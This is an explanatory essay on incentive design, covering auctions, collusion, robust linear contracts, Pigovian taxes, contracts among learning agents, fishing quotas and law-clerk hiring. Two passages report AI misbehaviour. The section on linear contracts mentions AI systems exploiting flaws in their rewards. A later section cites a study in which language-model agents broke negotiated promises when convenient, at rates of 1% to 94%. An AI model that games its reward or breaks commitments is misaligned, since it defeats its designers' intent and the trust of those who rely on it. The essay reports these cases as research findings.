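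*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that this extends beyond VCG. It considers one buyer and one seller with independent private values, each free to walk away. When it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can generally guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens and no others do.

A fixed price needs no subsidy and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it misses some trades. If the factory's saving and the town's harm are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, a price of 6 achieves three-quarters of the possible gains on average. At that price, a town that would suffer harm of 7 refuses to sell, even to a factory that would save 11.

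There are several ways around the theorem. A government could subsidise the deal or make taking part compulsory. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. In the same paper, Garratt and Pycia show that even two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if what they will pay depends strongly enough on their wealth.

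### An organiser who breaks the rules

In a second-price auction, an auctioneer who receives sealed bids of 10, 8 and 5 can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was 9.90, and the winner cannot check. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by cheating in ways that no single bidder could detect. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was considerably higher than the next one, and a trade newsletter's report that some auctioneers of online advertising raised the minimum price after seeing the bids.

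Akbarpour and Li studied revenue-maximising auctions in which the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, only winners pay, and the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution. They proved that no such auction can use sealed bids, make honesty always best and be credible. Honesty isn't always best in a first-price auction, but the winner knows exactly what it should pay. An ascending auction meets the other two conditions without sealed bids. When the second bidder leaves at 8, the auctioneer could pretend that someone is still competing and keep raising the price. But it doesn't know that the last bidder would stay until 10, so it might lose the sale. With the right minimum price, that risk outweighs the gain. The ascending clock auction that helped language models bid honestly therefore also protects bidders from the auctioneer.

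An auction designer may have to make one kind of cheating easier to make another harder. Publishing every bid with the bidder's name would expose most false prices, but it would also help colluders check that their partners had kept their promises. The FCC hid bidders' identities to make retaliation harder.

Later work found cheats that Akbarpour and Li had not considered. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) showed that if the seller's cost is secret, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible. The new cheats involve changing the timing or the minimum price during the auction. An ascending auction can still be credible, but a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, may not be. A year earlier, *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) had identified the Dutch auction as the optimal format with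 the strongest protection against fake bidders working for the seller. Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions about what the seller knows.

### Owners who mislead their own software

Kolumbus and Nisan found that in second-price auctions, a user who values an item at 0.4 can gain by telling their bidding program that the value is 1. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* treats the owners of such programs as players in a second game, in which each owner chooses what to tell their program.

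In one of its examples, two firms use programs that learn how much to produce. With the numbers scaled up, the price is 100 minus total output, and the true cost of making each unit is 50.

| Costs the owners report | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both report 50 (honest)** | 16.7 each | 66.7 | 278 each |
| **One reports 37.5, the other 50** | 25 and 12.5 | 62.5 | 313 and 156 |
| **Both report 40** | 20 each | 60 | 200 each |

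The firm that understates its cost gets a program that produces too much, but the rival's program learns to produce less in response, and the firm gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. In the equilibrium between the owners, both report a cost of 40 and earn less than if both had been honest. Buyers benefit from the lower price.

When advertisers misreport their values to their bidding programs, the auctioneer can lose revenue. Kolumbus and Nisan analysed an auction in which two advertisers with equal values compete for two positions, the lower of which gets half as many clicks, and each pays what it bids. When both advertisers give their programs their true values, the auctioneer receives 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium between strategic advertisers, one exaggerates its value as much as possible, the other understates its value somewhat, and the auctioneer receives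 11%. Without any agreement, the advertisers get much of what they would get as a cartel.

### What the repairs require

Designers can try to make collusion pointless instead of detecting it. Suppose a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid, which averages 8. If the suppliers collude, one bids 12, so the buyer pays 12.

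*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) proposes a different payment rule. In this example, the buyer always pays 8 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to do the job. In equilibrium, suppliers with costs of 3 and 9 bid 7 and 9. The cheaper supplier does the job for 7 and gains 4, and the other keeps the remaining 1. Their combined gain is always 8 minus the cost of the job, so it is largest when the cheaper supplier does it, which is already the outcome of the auction.

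The buyer needs to know the range of likely costs to choose the figure of 8. If costs ran from 0 to 6, the price in an ordinary auction without collusion would average 4, and the buyer would be paying twice that. The suppliers must also be willing to take risks, since the higher bidder loses money when the lower bid is above 8. And they must decide separately whether to take part, because if they colluded on that decision, they could both refuse whenever their costs were above 8.

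Colluders don't know each other's costs either, and Che and Kim use this to extend their method to many other settings. Once the agents owe the designer a fixed amount, they have no outside money to keep one another honest, much like the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The method works less well when one agent's information reveals something about another's. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that resisting collusion then made decisions about a public good less efficient. Che and Kim show that this loss of efficiency often disappears with three or more agents.

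A buyer may want a rule that makes honesty each supplier's best strategy, whatever the others do. Hagen (2023) proves that if suppliers can trade both money and goods among themselves, the buyer must then offer a fixed price per unit. It can't use the suppliers' bids to find a better price, so it has to know a good one beforehand.

Identity checks stop false names only if the auctioneer can tell which names belong to the same bidder. A firm that can't register twice might collude instead, by asking a friendly company to bid for it. Rules that resist false names without checks may not cover a bidder who enters under several names, waits for the result and then withdraws some of the bids, so *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) requires a stronger kind of protection.

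Other designs rely less on what agents believe about one another. In *Robust Implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) look for rules under which agents reach the intended outcome by ruling out reports that are always worse than some other report. The designer doesn't need to know these beliefs, but does need to know that each agent's value doesn't depend too much on the others' information.

### Fewer gaps, but sometimes large ones

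This resembles the earlier cycle of patches and substitutes. Protection against false names led to the study of withdrawn bids, and protection against dishonest auctioneers led to cheats that use timing. But these gaps are easier to anticipate, because a designer who has proved that honesty is best can check the proof's assumptions to see where cheating might still occur. A regulator who bans solvent A has no comparable list of the solvents that might replace it. The designer's list can still omit whatever the model leaves out, as the secret seller's cost showed.

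Many of the remaining substitutes are also harder to use, because they may require a partner, a second identity or a good guess at a rival's bid. The designer has to judge how easily bidders in a particular market could meet those requirements. Being harder to use doesn't make the substitutes less harmful. Firm B cut its payment from 10 to nothing by using a second name.

Prohibitions can help prevent what incentive-compatible rules cannot. Klemperer (2002) warns that ascending auctions are very vulnerable to collusion, and calls for stronger antitrust policy in auction markets as well as better auction design. A law against bidding agreements doesn't have to list every dishonest bid, and a member of a bidding ring can report the others. But the law wouldn't apply to a firm that enters a false cost into its own software, because the firm has made no agreement with anyone.

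## Tying pay to results when the possible actions cannot be listed

An auctioneer decides which bids the software will accept, so a proof about bidding can cover all of them. An employer can't list all of a worker's possible actions, because the worker may know shortcuts that the employer has never heard of. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considered an employer who knows only some of the worker's possible actions and judges each pay scheme by the lowest average profit it could leave her with. Carroll proved that, by that measure, no scheme does better than paying a fixed share of output.

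### What a share guarantees

Suppose the employer knows of one job the worker can do, which produces output worth 100 and costs the worker 25 in effort. She offers a share a of the output, so the job would leave the worker with 100a − 25. The worker will prefer an unknown action only if it leaves them at least as well off. Effort never costs less than zero, so their pay from that action must be at least 100a − 25. Since pay is a times output, output must average at least 100 − 25/a. The employer keeps the rest, so her profit is at least:

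(1 − a)(100 − 25/a)

| Worker's share | Worker's payoff from the known job | Lowest possible output | Employer's guaranteed profit | Employer's profit from the known job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| **40%** | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| **50%** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| **60%** | 35 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| **75%** | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |

The guarantee is highest at a share of one half. At worst, the worker then finds an effortless way to produce slightly more than 50. The worker still switches to this substitute, and the employer's profit falls from 50 to about 25, but any substitute that attracts the worker must also earn the employer something.

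A cheaper scheme would be to pay 26 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. The known job would then leave the worker with 1 and the employer with 74. But suppose the worker can also take an effortless gamble that produces 100 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns the worker 1.30 on average, so they take it, and the employer's average profit drops to 3.70. If she bans that gamble, the worker may find another. Under the half share, the gamble would earn the worker only 2.50 on average, compared with 25 from the known job.

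A bigger bonus would fix this. Paying 50 for an output of 100 also guarantees the employer 25, so a share isn't always the only best scheme. Carroll shows that a share is the only best scheme if every known action, apart from doing nothing, could lead to any level of output.

The general proof plots every action, including gambles, as a point on a graph of average pay against average output. The worker accepts only points that pay at least as much as the known actions would leave them with, and one of those points is the worst for the employer. Carroll draws a straight line through that point, with every other possible point on or below it. Used as a pay scheme, the line pays at least as much as the original at every level of output. The worker therefore demands at least as much from any unknown action as before, and because higher pay along the line always comes with higher profit for the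 employer, her guaranteed profit is at least as high as it was. If the line pays something for zero output, she can drop that fixed amount without affecting the worker's choice, which leaves a simple share of output.

### What the theorem assumes

This is a formal argument for aligning payoffs instead of listing actions. Pay depends only on output, so the employer doesn't have to revise the scheme when the worker finds a new action. But the theorem compares pay schemes only with one another. Nobody in the model can observe what the worker does, so the theorem can't show that paying a share of output is better than a prohibition someone could enforce.

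The unknown actions can also be of any kind. Carroll notes that the result might not hold if they all had to be close to the known ones. An employer who was sure workers would move only to the nearest unblocked strategy might therefore do better with a more specific scheme.

The most important assumption is that the employer measures output correctly and cares about nothing else. If the worker can effortlessly fake an output of 100 when the true output is zero, the half share earns them 50, twice what they net from the honest job, and the employer loses 50. Even without fraud, a share of measured output draws effort away from unmeasured tasks, as test-score bonuses did for the teacher. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the reward function for training a language model as an incomplete contract of this kind, which leaves out some of what the designer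 wants. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with using the same idea in 2019 to explain why AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards.

Some actions might benefit the worker directly, such as using the employer's equipment for a private business. If such benefits could be worth up to 11, the best share in the example rises to 60% and the guaranteed profit falls to 16. If they could reach 75, no pay scheme guarantees any profit. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the worker might steal all the output.

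Pay in the model also cannot be negative. Otherwise the employer could sell the worker the right to all the output for 75 and keep the money whatever the worker did.

Learning agents rarely choose exactly the best action, and according to *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025), even slightly worse choices can greatly reduce the profit of the principal (here, the employer). Under the bonus of 26, a worker who settles for a payoff within 1 of the best available might do nothing, and the employer's profit would fall from 74 to zero. The same tolerance under the half share lowers her guaranteed profit only from 25 to 24.

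In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) show that the employer can guarantee herself more than a single fixed share would by drawing the share at random before offering it. In the example, their formula gives a guarantee of about 38 instead of 25, with shares drawn between zero and about 62%. This works because the action that is worst for her at one share does less damage at another. The advantage disappears if the available actions can depend on the share drawn, so it might not last against a worker who looks for new shortcuts after seeing the offer.

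Shares also tend to give the best guarantees for teams, according to *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), although Kambhampati and colleagues cite several related models in which other schemes do better.

### Charging agents for the harm they cause

A share of output aligns a worker's payoff with an employer's. When agents harm one another, charging each agent an amount equal to the harm it causes aligns its payoff with everyone's total payoff. Economists call this charge a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Like a share of output, it works without a list of possible actions. It also lets an agent continue if its gain exceeds the harm, which a prohibition would not.

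The charge works only as well as the regulator measures the harm. Suppose each solvent in the factory example does harm of 12, and the regulator charges for the harm a gauge records.

| | Accurate gauge | Gauge records half of all harm | Gauge records all of A's harm but a quarter of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dump A** | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| **Dump B** | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Treat the waste** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

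If the gauge underestimates all harm equally, the factory keeps dumping solvent A. If it mostly misses solvent B, the charge works like a narrow penalty and the factory switches to B. If the gauge overestimates harm, the charge can stop activities whose benefits exceed their true harm.

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a tax planner to set such charges for reinforcement learners. One test was Cleanup, a game in which agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone clears waste from a nearby river. Clearing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. The planner saw every agent's actions and learned taxes and allowances that raised the group's total reward. In an example with five agents, two collected apples full time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full time and received a large allowance, and the other two did both jobs.

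Taxes worked well here partly because the simulation gave the planner an exact measure of everyone's reward, which a regulator of a real river would have to estimate.

### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also arrange charges among themselves. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. Any other agent can veto the rule. If everyone accepts, the transfers happen automatically.

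Suppose the players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 1.5. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 1.5 instead of 3, while cooperating still earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 instead of 0, while defecting still earns 1. Both players therefore cooperate, and both have reason to accept the agreement because they each get 2 instead of 1.

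The paper's main theorem covers games in which agents can see everything relevant and one of them proposes the contract. If the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. The proposer can keep the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand a signing payment of 1, leaving it with 3 and the other player with the same 1 as before. If more than one agent can propose contracts, the total may fall short of the maximum.

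The contract in the proof penalises every departure from the best joint plan, so it is more like a list of permitted actions than like Carroll's share. Enforcing it also requires identifying who departed from the plan.

In the experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues designed simpler contracts by hand and let the agents choose one number. In Cleanup, the number was the payment for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, where apples grow faster near other apples, it was the fee for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. That fee has a sharp cutoff, like the penalty on the cleaning robot's speed, so an agent can eat an apple with exactly four neighbours without incurring the fee. The paper doesn't report whether agents did this.

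Standard training on these contracts did poorly in the larger Cleanup games, probably because the proposer had to judge contracts before the agents had learned how to act under them. It worked better to train agents under randomly chosen contracts first and then teach the proposer which to offer. Across five games with two, four or eight agents, this two-stage method earned a higher total reward than training agents separately or letting them give each other gifts, except in Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to stay out of each other's way.

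Contracts also need something agents can transfer. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, notes that an item with sentimental value may be worth much less to its recipient.

### Agents that learn to reward each other

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents reward each other without signed contracts. Each agent learns both how to act and what rewards to give others, and giving rewards lowers its own score. To set the rewards, it works out how they would change the recipient's next learning step, and how that change would affect its own score.

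The test was a game called Escape Room, where one of two agents has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave and gain 10. The best total is therefore 9. Agents that could reward each other came close to it, whereas ordinary learners ended up with negative totals. Treating "give a reward" as another action was unreliable, because the benefit appears only in later games, after the recipient has learned from the reward.

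In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other collected apples and rewarded it. Yang and colleagues tested the rewarding agent on scripted partners during training. At first it gave much larger rewards for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 games, it was also rewarding misses. They suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. A new partner could then have earned rewards without cleaning anything.

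An agent that sets rewards also serves its own interests rather than the group's. When only one player in the prisoner's dilemma could give rewards, it rewarded the other for cooperating and defected itself. With the payoffs used here, the two together earned about 3 per round instead of a possible 4.

The method may also depend on a convenient setting. In the original Cleanup experiments, agents always faced the same way and could clean only from the river. When Hua and colleagues let them turn, the reward-giving agents failed to learn efficient behaviour, but the tax planner still came close to the best total. Hua and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they may have tuned the competitor less carefully.

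### Promises that cost little in the end

Sometimes a designer only needs to move agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one. In the earlier pricing example, the penalty on messages left two equilibria, matching high prices and competing. Against a rival that matches, competing earns 2 and matching earns 3. Suppose a mediator promises 1.10 to any seller that competes while its rival matches. Competing then earns 3.10 against a matching rival, which is more than matching earns, and it was already the better choice against a rival that competes. Once both sellers compete, the mediator pays nothing.

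Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, proved that payments like this work on any no-regret learners, such as the algorithm that faced the coin-tossing seller. If players choose their actions at the same time, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Playing 16 times as many rounds therefore halves the upper bound on each.

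No fixed total budget is enough for every length of game. Sellers that match prices are already at an equilibrium, and over enough rounds a fixed sum becomes so small that a no-regret learner need not respond to it. Steering is also harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves players make. In that case, a fixed cap on payments per round is not generally enough, but a cap that grows with the length of the game is.

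The payments shrink toward zero only if the target is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to keep paying each cooperator at least 1 every round, because defecting against a cooperator always earns 1 more.

The promise of 1.10 also depended on knowing the sellers' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a mediator can learn agents' payoffs by paying them and watching how they respond, and can then steer them. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes one method, in which the mediator pays a seller's rival to keep matching and offers the seller various bonuses for competing. If the seller switches at a bonus of about 1, matching must have been worth about 1 more than competing. The mediator has to repeat this for each action, so unlike Carroll's employer, it needs a complete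 list of actions. If sellers later found another way to collude, the old promise might be too small.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies a case where the party affected by an agent's actions makes the payments itself. It proves that suitable payments can recover the highest total welfare even while both sides are still learning.

### Contracts that language models write themselves

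Language-model agents can negotiate contracts in ordinary words, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that they broke them when it was convenient. Prohibiting violations, or telling agents that they would deal with each other repeatedly, made them more reliable but often greatly reduced what they gained from the contracts.

Automatic enforcement did better in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026). Two copies of the same model crossed a board of coloured squares, and each needed chips of the right colour to move. They could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, the six models tested broke an average of 32% of these promises when payment came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

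In one version, a second model turned the negotiated agreement into code that made the payments automatically. This raised the average total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, a model reread the negotiation on each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. The table shows how often both players finished on boards where neither could finish alone.

| Type of agreement | Both players finished |
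|---|---|
| **No contract** | 61% |
| **Contract in ordinary language** | 46% |
| **Contract in code** | 79% |

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few for both players to finish, so the agents still had to make further deals. Those with a contract in ordinary language proposed only about half as many deals as those with the other kind. They often turned deals down because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

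Wyse and colleagues also let players agree to share the points they earned for finishing. This is closer to Carroll's scheme, because payment depends on the result rather than on particular moves. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, these contracts were often very unequal. On 39% of these boards, only one player received any points from the other.

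## Fishing quotas and hiring matches as tests of changed incentives

For years, authorities in commercial fishing and in the hiring of young professionals added one restriction after another. Some then changed the incentives, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

### The race to fish

Fishery regulators often set a limit on the year's total catch and close the season when the fleet reaches it. No boat has a reserved share of the limit, so each boat owner gains by catching fish before the others do.

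Suppose 100 boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and each catches 1 tonne a day, so the season lasts ten days. A tonne sells for 1. A bigger engine costs 4 a season and doubles a boat's daily catch. The table shows one owner's profit.

| Owner's choice | Shared limit, others keep old engines | Shared limit, others buy bigger engines | Individual quota of 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the old engine** | 10 | 5 | 10 |
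| **Buy the bigger engine** | 15.8 | 6 | 6 |

Under the shared limit, each owner earns more with the bigger engine whatever the others do, so buying one is like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. When everyone has bought one, the season lasts five days, each boat still catches 10 tonnes, and every owner is 4 worse off. If the regulator then restricts engines, owners can turn to longer boats, more hooks or larger crews. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Slowing the race to fish*, note that competitors in such a race overinvest in their vessels.

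An individual quota gives each owner a fixed share of the catch limit, which in most programmes the owner can sell. A faster boat then doesn't let the owner catch more fish over the season, so the owner has no reason to pay for one.

Off Alaska, the Pacific halibut season fell from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 in 1980, and by the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing one another in openings of two or three days. IPHC (1993), a history of the fishery by the International Pacific Halibut Commission, attributes the shrinking US season to more vessels and better efficiency. Canada capped its fleet at 435 licensed vessels in 1979, but their owners could still fish harder, and the Canadian season shrank from about 65 days in 1980 to 6 in 1990.

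Alaska introduced individual quotas in 1995, and that year's season ran from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024). These dates show only when boats were allowed to fish, but regulators could hardly have left the season open for eight months if the race had continued. The halibut fishery off Washington, Oregon and California had no individual quotas and kept its one-day openings, so whatever lengthened the Alaskan season did not affect halibut fishing everywhere. The Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, records that the fleet off these three states was likely to exceed its limit in the first ten hours.

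Regulators had shortened the seasons to prevent overfishing, and the restriction seems to have protected the halibut. Annual catches still reached nearly 80 million pounds. But owners wasted money racing each other for the fish, so the main benefit of quotas in Alaska was to end that waste.

### Collapse and season length

Other fisheries have done much worse than Alaskan halibut. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compiled data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted individual quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate was about half as high among fisheries with quotas as among those without.

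Before quotas began to spread in the late 1970s, the fisheries that later adopted them were heading towards collapse much like the rest, which suggests that governments hadn't simply given quotas to healthier fisheries. Costello and colleagues also compared fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, genus or species. Without quotas, the share of fisheries in collapse rose by 0.54 percentage points a year, and each year under quotas offset between 0.37 and 0.54 points of that rise. A further gap of about 7 points between fisheries with and without quotas didn't depend on how long the quotas had been in place, and may partly reflect which fisheries adopted them.

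A small catch can mean that few fish remain or that a regulator has cut the limit to let them recover. Costello and colleagues used catches because nobody had a worldwide database of fish stocks. They got similar or stronger results with stricter definitions of collapse.

The study can't separate the effect of individual shares from the effect of a well-enforced total catch limit. Its quotas divided up a limit that scientists had set, and someone had to check what each boat landed, while many of the other fisheries may have had no effective limit at all. The same problem affects a simulation in which every fishery adopts quotas in 1970 and only 9% are in collapse by 2003, since some governments couldn't have enforced the quotas.

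Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested how catch shares, such as individual quotas, affect the race itself. Their analysis covered 39 US fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). Birkenbach explains in an article for Sea Grant, a US coastal research programme, that they paired each fishery that adopted catch shares with a similar one that didn't adopt them at the same time. They then compared how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each pair. On average, catch shares lengthened the season.

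This is better evidence about incentives than the collapse study, because it measures the behaviour that quotas should change. It may understate the effect, since monthly data can't distinguish a two-day season from a four-week one. But in some fisheries with several species, the race shifted to the minor species, which crews caught faster to leave more time for the valuable ones.

### Discards and the division of quota

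Quotas also give fishing crews a reason to throw fish away. Suppose a boat has a quota of 10 tonnes, and half of what it catches is small fish. Large fish sell for 6 a tonne and small fish for 2, and each tonne costs 1 to catch.

| | Tonnes caught | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land everything** | 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| **Land only large fish** | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The owner does better by discarding the small fish, which is known as high-grading. If the discarded fish die, the boat kills twice its quota, because the quota covers only fish landed at the dock, but every fish killed does harm. If observers or cameras counted the whole catch against the quota, discarding would reduce the profit to 20 and the owner would land everything.

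Owning a share of the fishery is a weak reason not to discard fish. A healthier stock makes the share more valuable, but someone with 1% of the quota suffers only 1% of the damage from their own discards. Discarding wouldn't show up in the size or timing of recorded catches, so the two studies can't show how much of it quotas caused.

The other main objection is about who receives the quota. Critics quoted by Sea Grant say that catch shares concentrate quota in corporations at the expense of small-scale fishers and do nothing to protect stocks. In Alaska, the government gave the first shares to vessel owners according to their past catches. Crew members received none for their work on those boats, and newcomers generally had to buy shares. The programme limits how much quota one person can hold, so it still relies on a prohibition to deal with a side effect of the new incentives.

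Basing quotas on past catches can restart the race to fish, because owners who expect a quota programme can fish harder now to qualify for more later. Alaska avoided this by counting only catches up to 1990, the year before the regional fishery council recommended the programme.

Opposition to such programmes can stop them from spreading. Congress banned new individual quota programmes in US federal waters from 1996 to 2002. The Alaskan programme survived, with continued monitoring and political support. Three decades after the change, NOAA Fisheries' *IFQ Halibut/ Sablefish Fishing Year 2025* (2025) lists a halibut season of more than eight months.

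### Why job offers move earlier

Employers can race to hire people, much as fishing boats race to catch fish. US federal judges hire law clerks, usually recent law graduates, to assist them for a year or so. Judges can choose better if they wait until students have two years of grades. But a judge who hires after one year can take a promising student before other judges make an offer, so the others have to move earlier too. Most judges can end up worse off, even though each has a good reason to hurry.

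Students contribute to early hiring by accepting "exploding offers", which expire before they can hear from other employers. A student who refuses one may end up with no job. The same pressure once led hospitals to recruit medical students two years before their jobs began, and US colleges to promise athletic scholarships to children in the eighth grade.

*The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2007) traces the attempts to set a common starting date for hiring clerks. The last two rows of the table bring the history up to date.

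| First used | What judges were asked to wait for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **1983** | September of students' third year, to consider applications | Many judges ignored the date, and the rule was soon dropped |
| **1986** | April of the second year, to review applications | Many judges ignored it again |
| **1989 (proposed)** | March of the second year, to interview | 75% of judges agreed, but the plan required 85% |
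| **1990** | Noon on 1 May of the second year, to make offers | Judges and students reached understandings beforehand |
| **1993** | March of the second year, to interview | More judges moved early over time, and the rule ended in 1998 |
| **2003** | September of the third year, to interview and make offers | The date later moved to June, and the plan officially ended in January 2014 |
| **2019** | June after the second year, for the whole process | Still in use, but some judges hire in the first year |

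In 1990, some judges who telephoned promptly at noon found that students had already accepted offers from judges with "fast watches". Later plans used the same date for interviews and offers, but judges still made informal contact earlier. One student heard from at least four "very interested" judges a few days before they could officially arrange interviews. In American college football, teams and the organisers of post-season bowl games similarly agreed on fixtures weeks before the official day.

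Avery and colleagues surveyed judges and students about the plan that began in 2003. In autumn 2004, 35% of the judges who responded had interviewed before the permitted date and 23% had made offers. Among students who had received an offer or were still waiting for one, the share whose first offer came early was 11% in 2004, 13% in 2005 and 22% in 2006. Different students responded each year, so the rise may not be real.

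Judges also had a permitted alternative to hiring students early. From 2005, the plan no longer covered people who had already graduated, and 60% of responding judges hired at least one graduate that year. Hiring graduates did less harm than early hiring because judges could see a graduate's full record.

The plan still delayed hiring by about a year, and most violations were a matter of days or weeks. Around 85% of responding judges preferred it to the old system. The dates were only recommendations, and nobody had the authority to punish judges for ignoring them. The repeated failures are therefore evidence against unenforced prohibitions, but they can't show whether a real penalty would have worked.

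The common date also made the final rush worse. One student had ten minutes to accept an offer. Another landed after a 35-minute flight to find three voicemails in which a judge made an offer, urged a quick reply and then withdrew it.

### How the medical match works

American hospitals went through much the same sequence in hiring. From 1945, medical schools withheld information about students until an agreed date, and hospitals responded by giving students less and less time to answer offers. In the early 1950s the hospitals and schools introduced a central match. Students and hospitals still arrange their own interviews, but each then sends a ranking to a clearinghouse, which assigns the places.

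The standard method is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Suppose three students want places at three hospitals that have one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | City | Hill | Lake |
| **Ben** | City | Lake | Hill |
| **Cal** | Lake | Hill | City |
| **City** | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| **Lake** | Ben | Cal | Ana |
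| **Hill** | Ana | Cal | Ben |

A computer makes proposals on the students' behalf, starting with their first choices. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best student who has proposed so far and rejects the others, who then propose to their next choice.

1. Ana and Ben propose to City, and Cal proposes to Lake. City keeps Ana and rejects Ben. Lake keeps Cal.
2. Ben proposes to Lake, which prefers Ben and drops Cal.
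3. Cal proposes to Hill, which has a free place. Nobody is left without one, so the assignments become final.

Ana goes to City, Ben to Lake and Cal to Hill. Ben would rather be at City, but City prefers Ana. Cal would rather be at Lake, but Lake prefers Ben. This assignment is stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both gain by leaving their matches for each other.

Students, the side that proposes, can safely rank hospitals honestly. Cal loses nothing by trying Lake first, because Hill judges a late proposal the same way as an early one. If hospitals filled their places permanently in the first round, a student might need to rank a safer hospital first.

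Hospitals don't have the same guarantee. City's favourite is Cal, and it can get Cal by claiming that nobody else is acceptable. It rejects both Ana and Ben in the first round. Ana proposes to Hill, and Ben takes Cal's place at Lake. Cal proposes to Hill, which prefers Ana, and so ends up at City. But City has to know the other rankings to be sure of this. If Hill had preferred Cal to Ana, City's place would have stayed empty. Since 1998, the US medical match has used a version in which students propose.

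A hospital in the match can wait for its favourite without losing its second choice, so it has much less to gain from an early offer. But City could still gain by offering Cal a place before the match and demanding an immediate answer, because Cal might accept for fear of getting nothing. The match therefore also relies on a binding agreement that participants sign, and a hospital that breaks it can face sanctions.

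Gastroenterology, a medical specialty, has its own hiring match. After that match lapsed, trainees had to answer offers before they could compare them, and fewer moved to a new hospital, city or state. This is useful evidence of the match's effect because the employers and the type of job stayed much the same. According to Avery and colleagues, dealing with binding agreements made before the match was critical to bringing it back.

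### Clerk hiring since 2019

Federal judges have never tried hiring clerks through a match. Avery and colleagues favoured a modified one, but they expected informal agreements with judges to be hard to break, and a student who has promised to work for a judge may not feel free to rank another first. They cite laboratory experiments that support this concern. We therefore can't assume the medical match would have worked as well for clerks.

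The current plan restricts both early hiring and exploding offers. Under its 2026 timetable (Lat 2026, *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch*), judges could accept applications from noon on 8 June, contact students from noon on 9 June, and hold interviews and make offers from noon on 10 June. They had to leave each offer open for at least 24 hours. The gap between contact and interviews was new that year, after complaints that the process was too rushed.

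Judges still face no formal penalty for ignoring the plan. In 2018 Justice Elena Kagan said that, when hiring her own clerks, she would consider whether judges and law schools had followed it. That gives some judges a reason to comply, because sending clerks to the Supreme Court adds to their prestige. The incentive is weaker for judges whose clerks are more likely to work for other justices.

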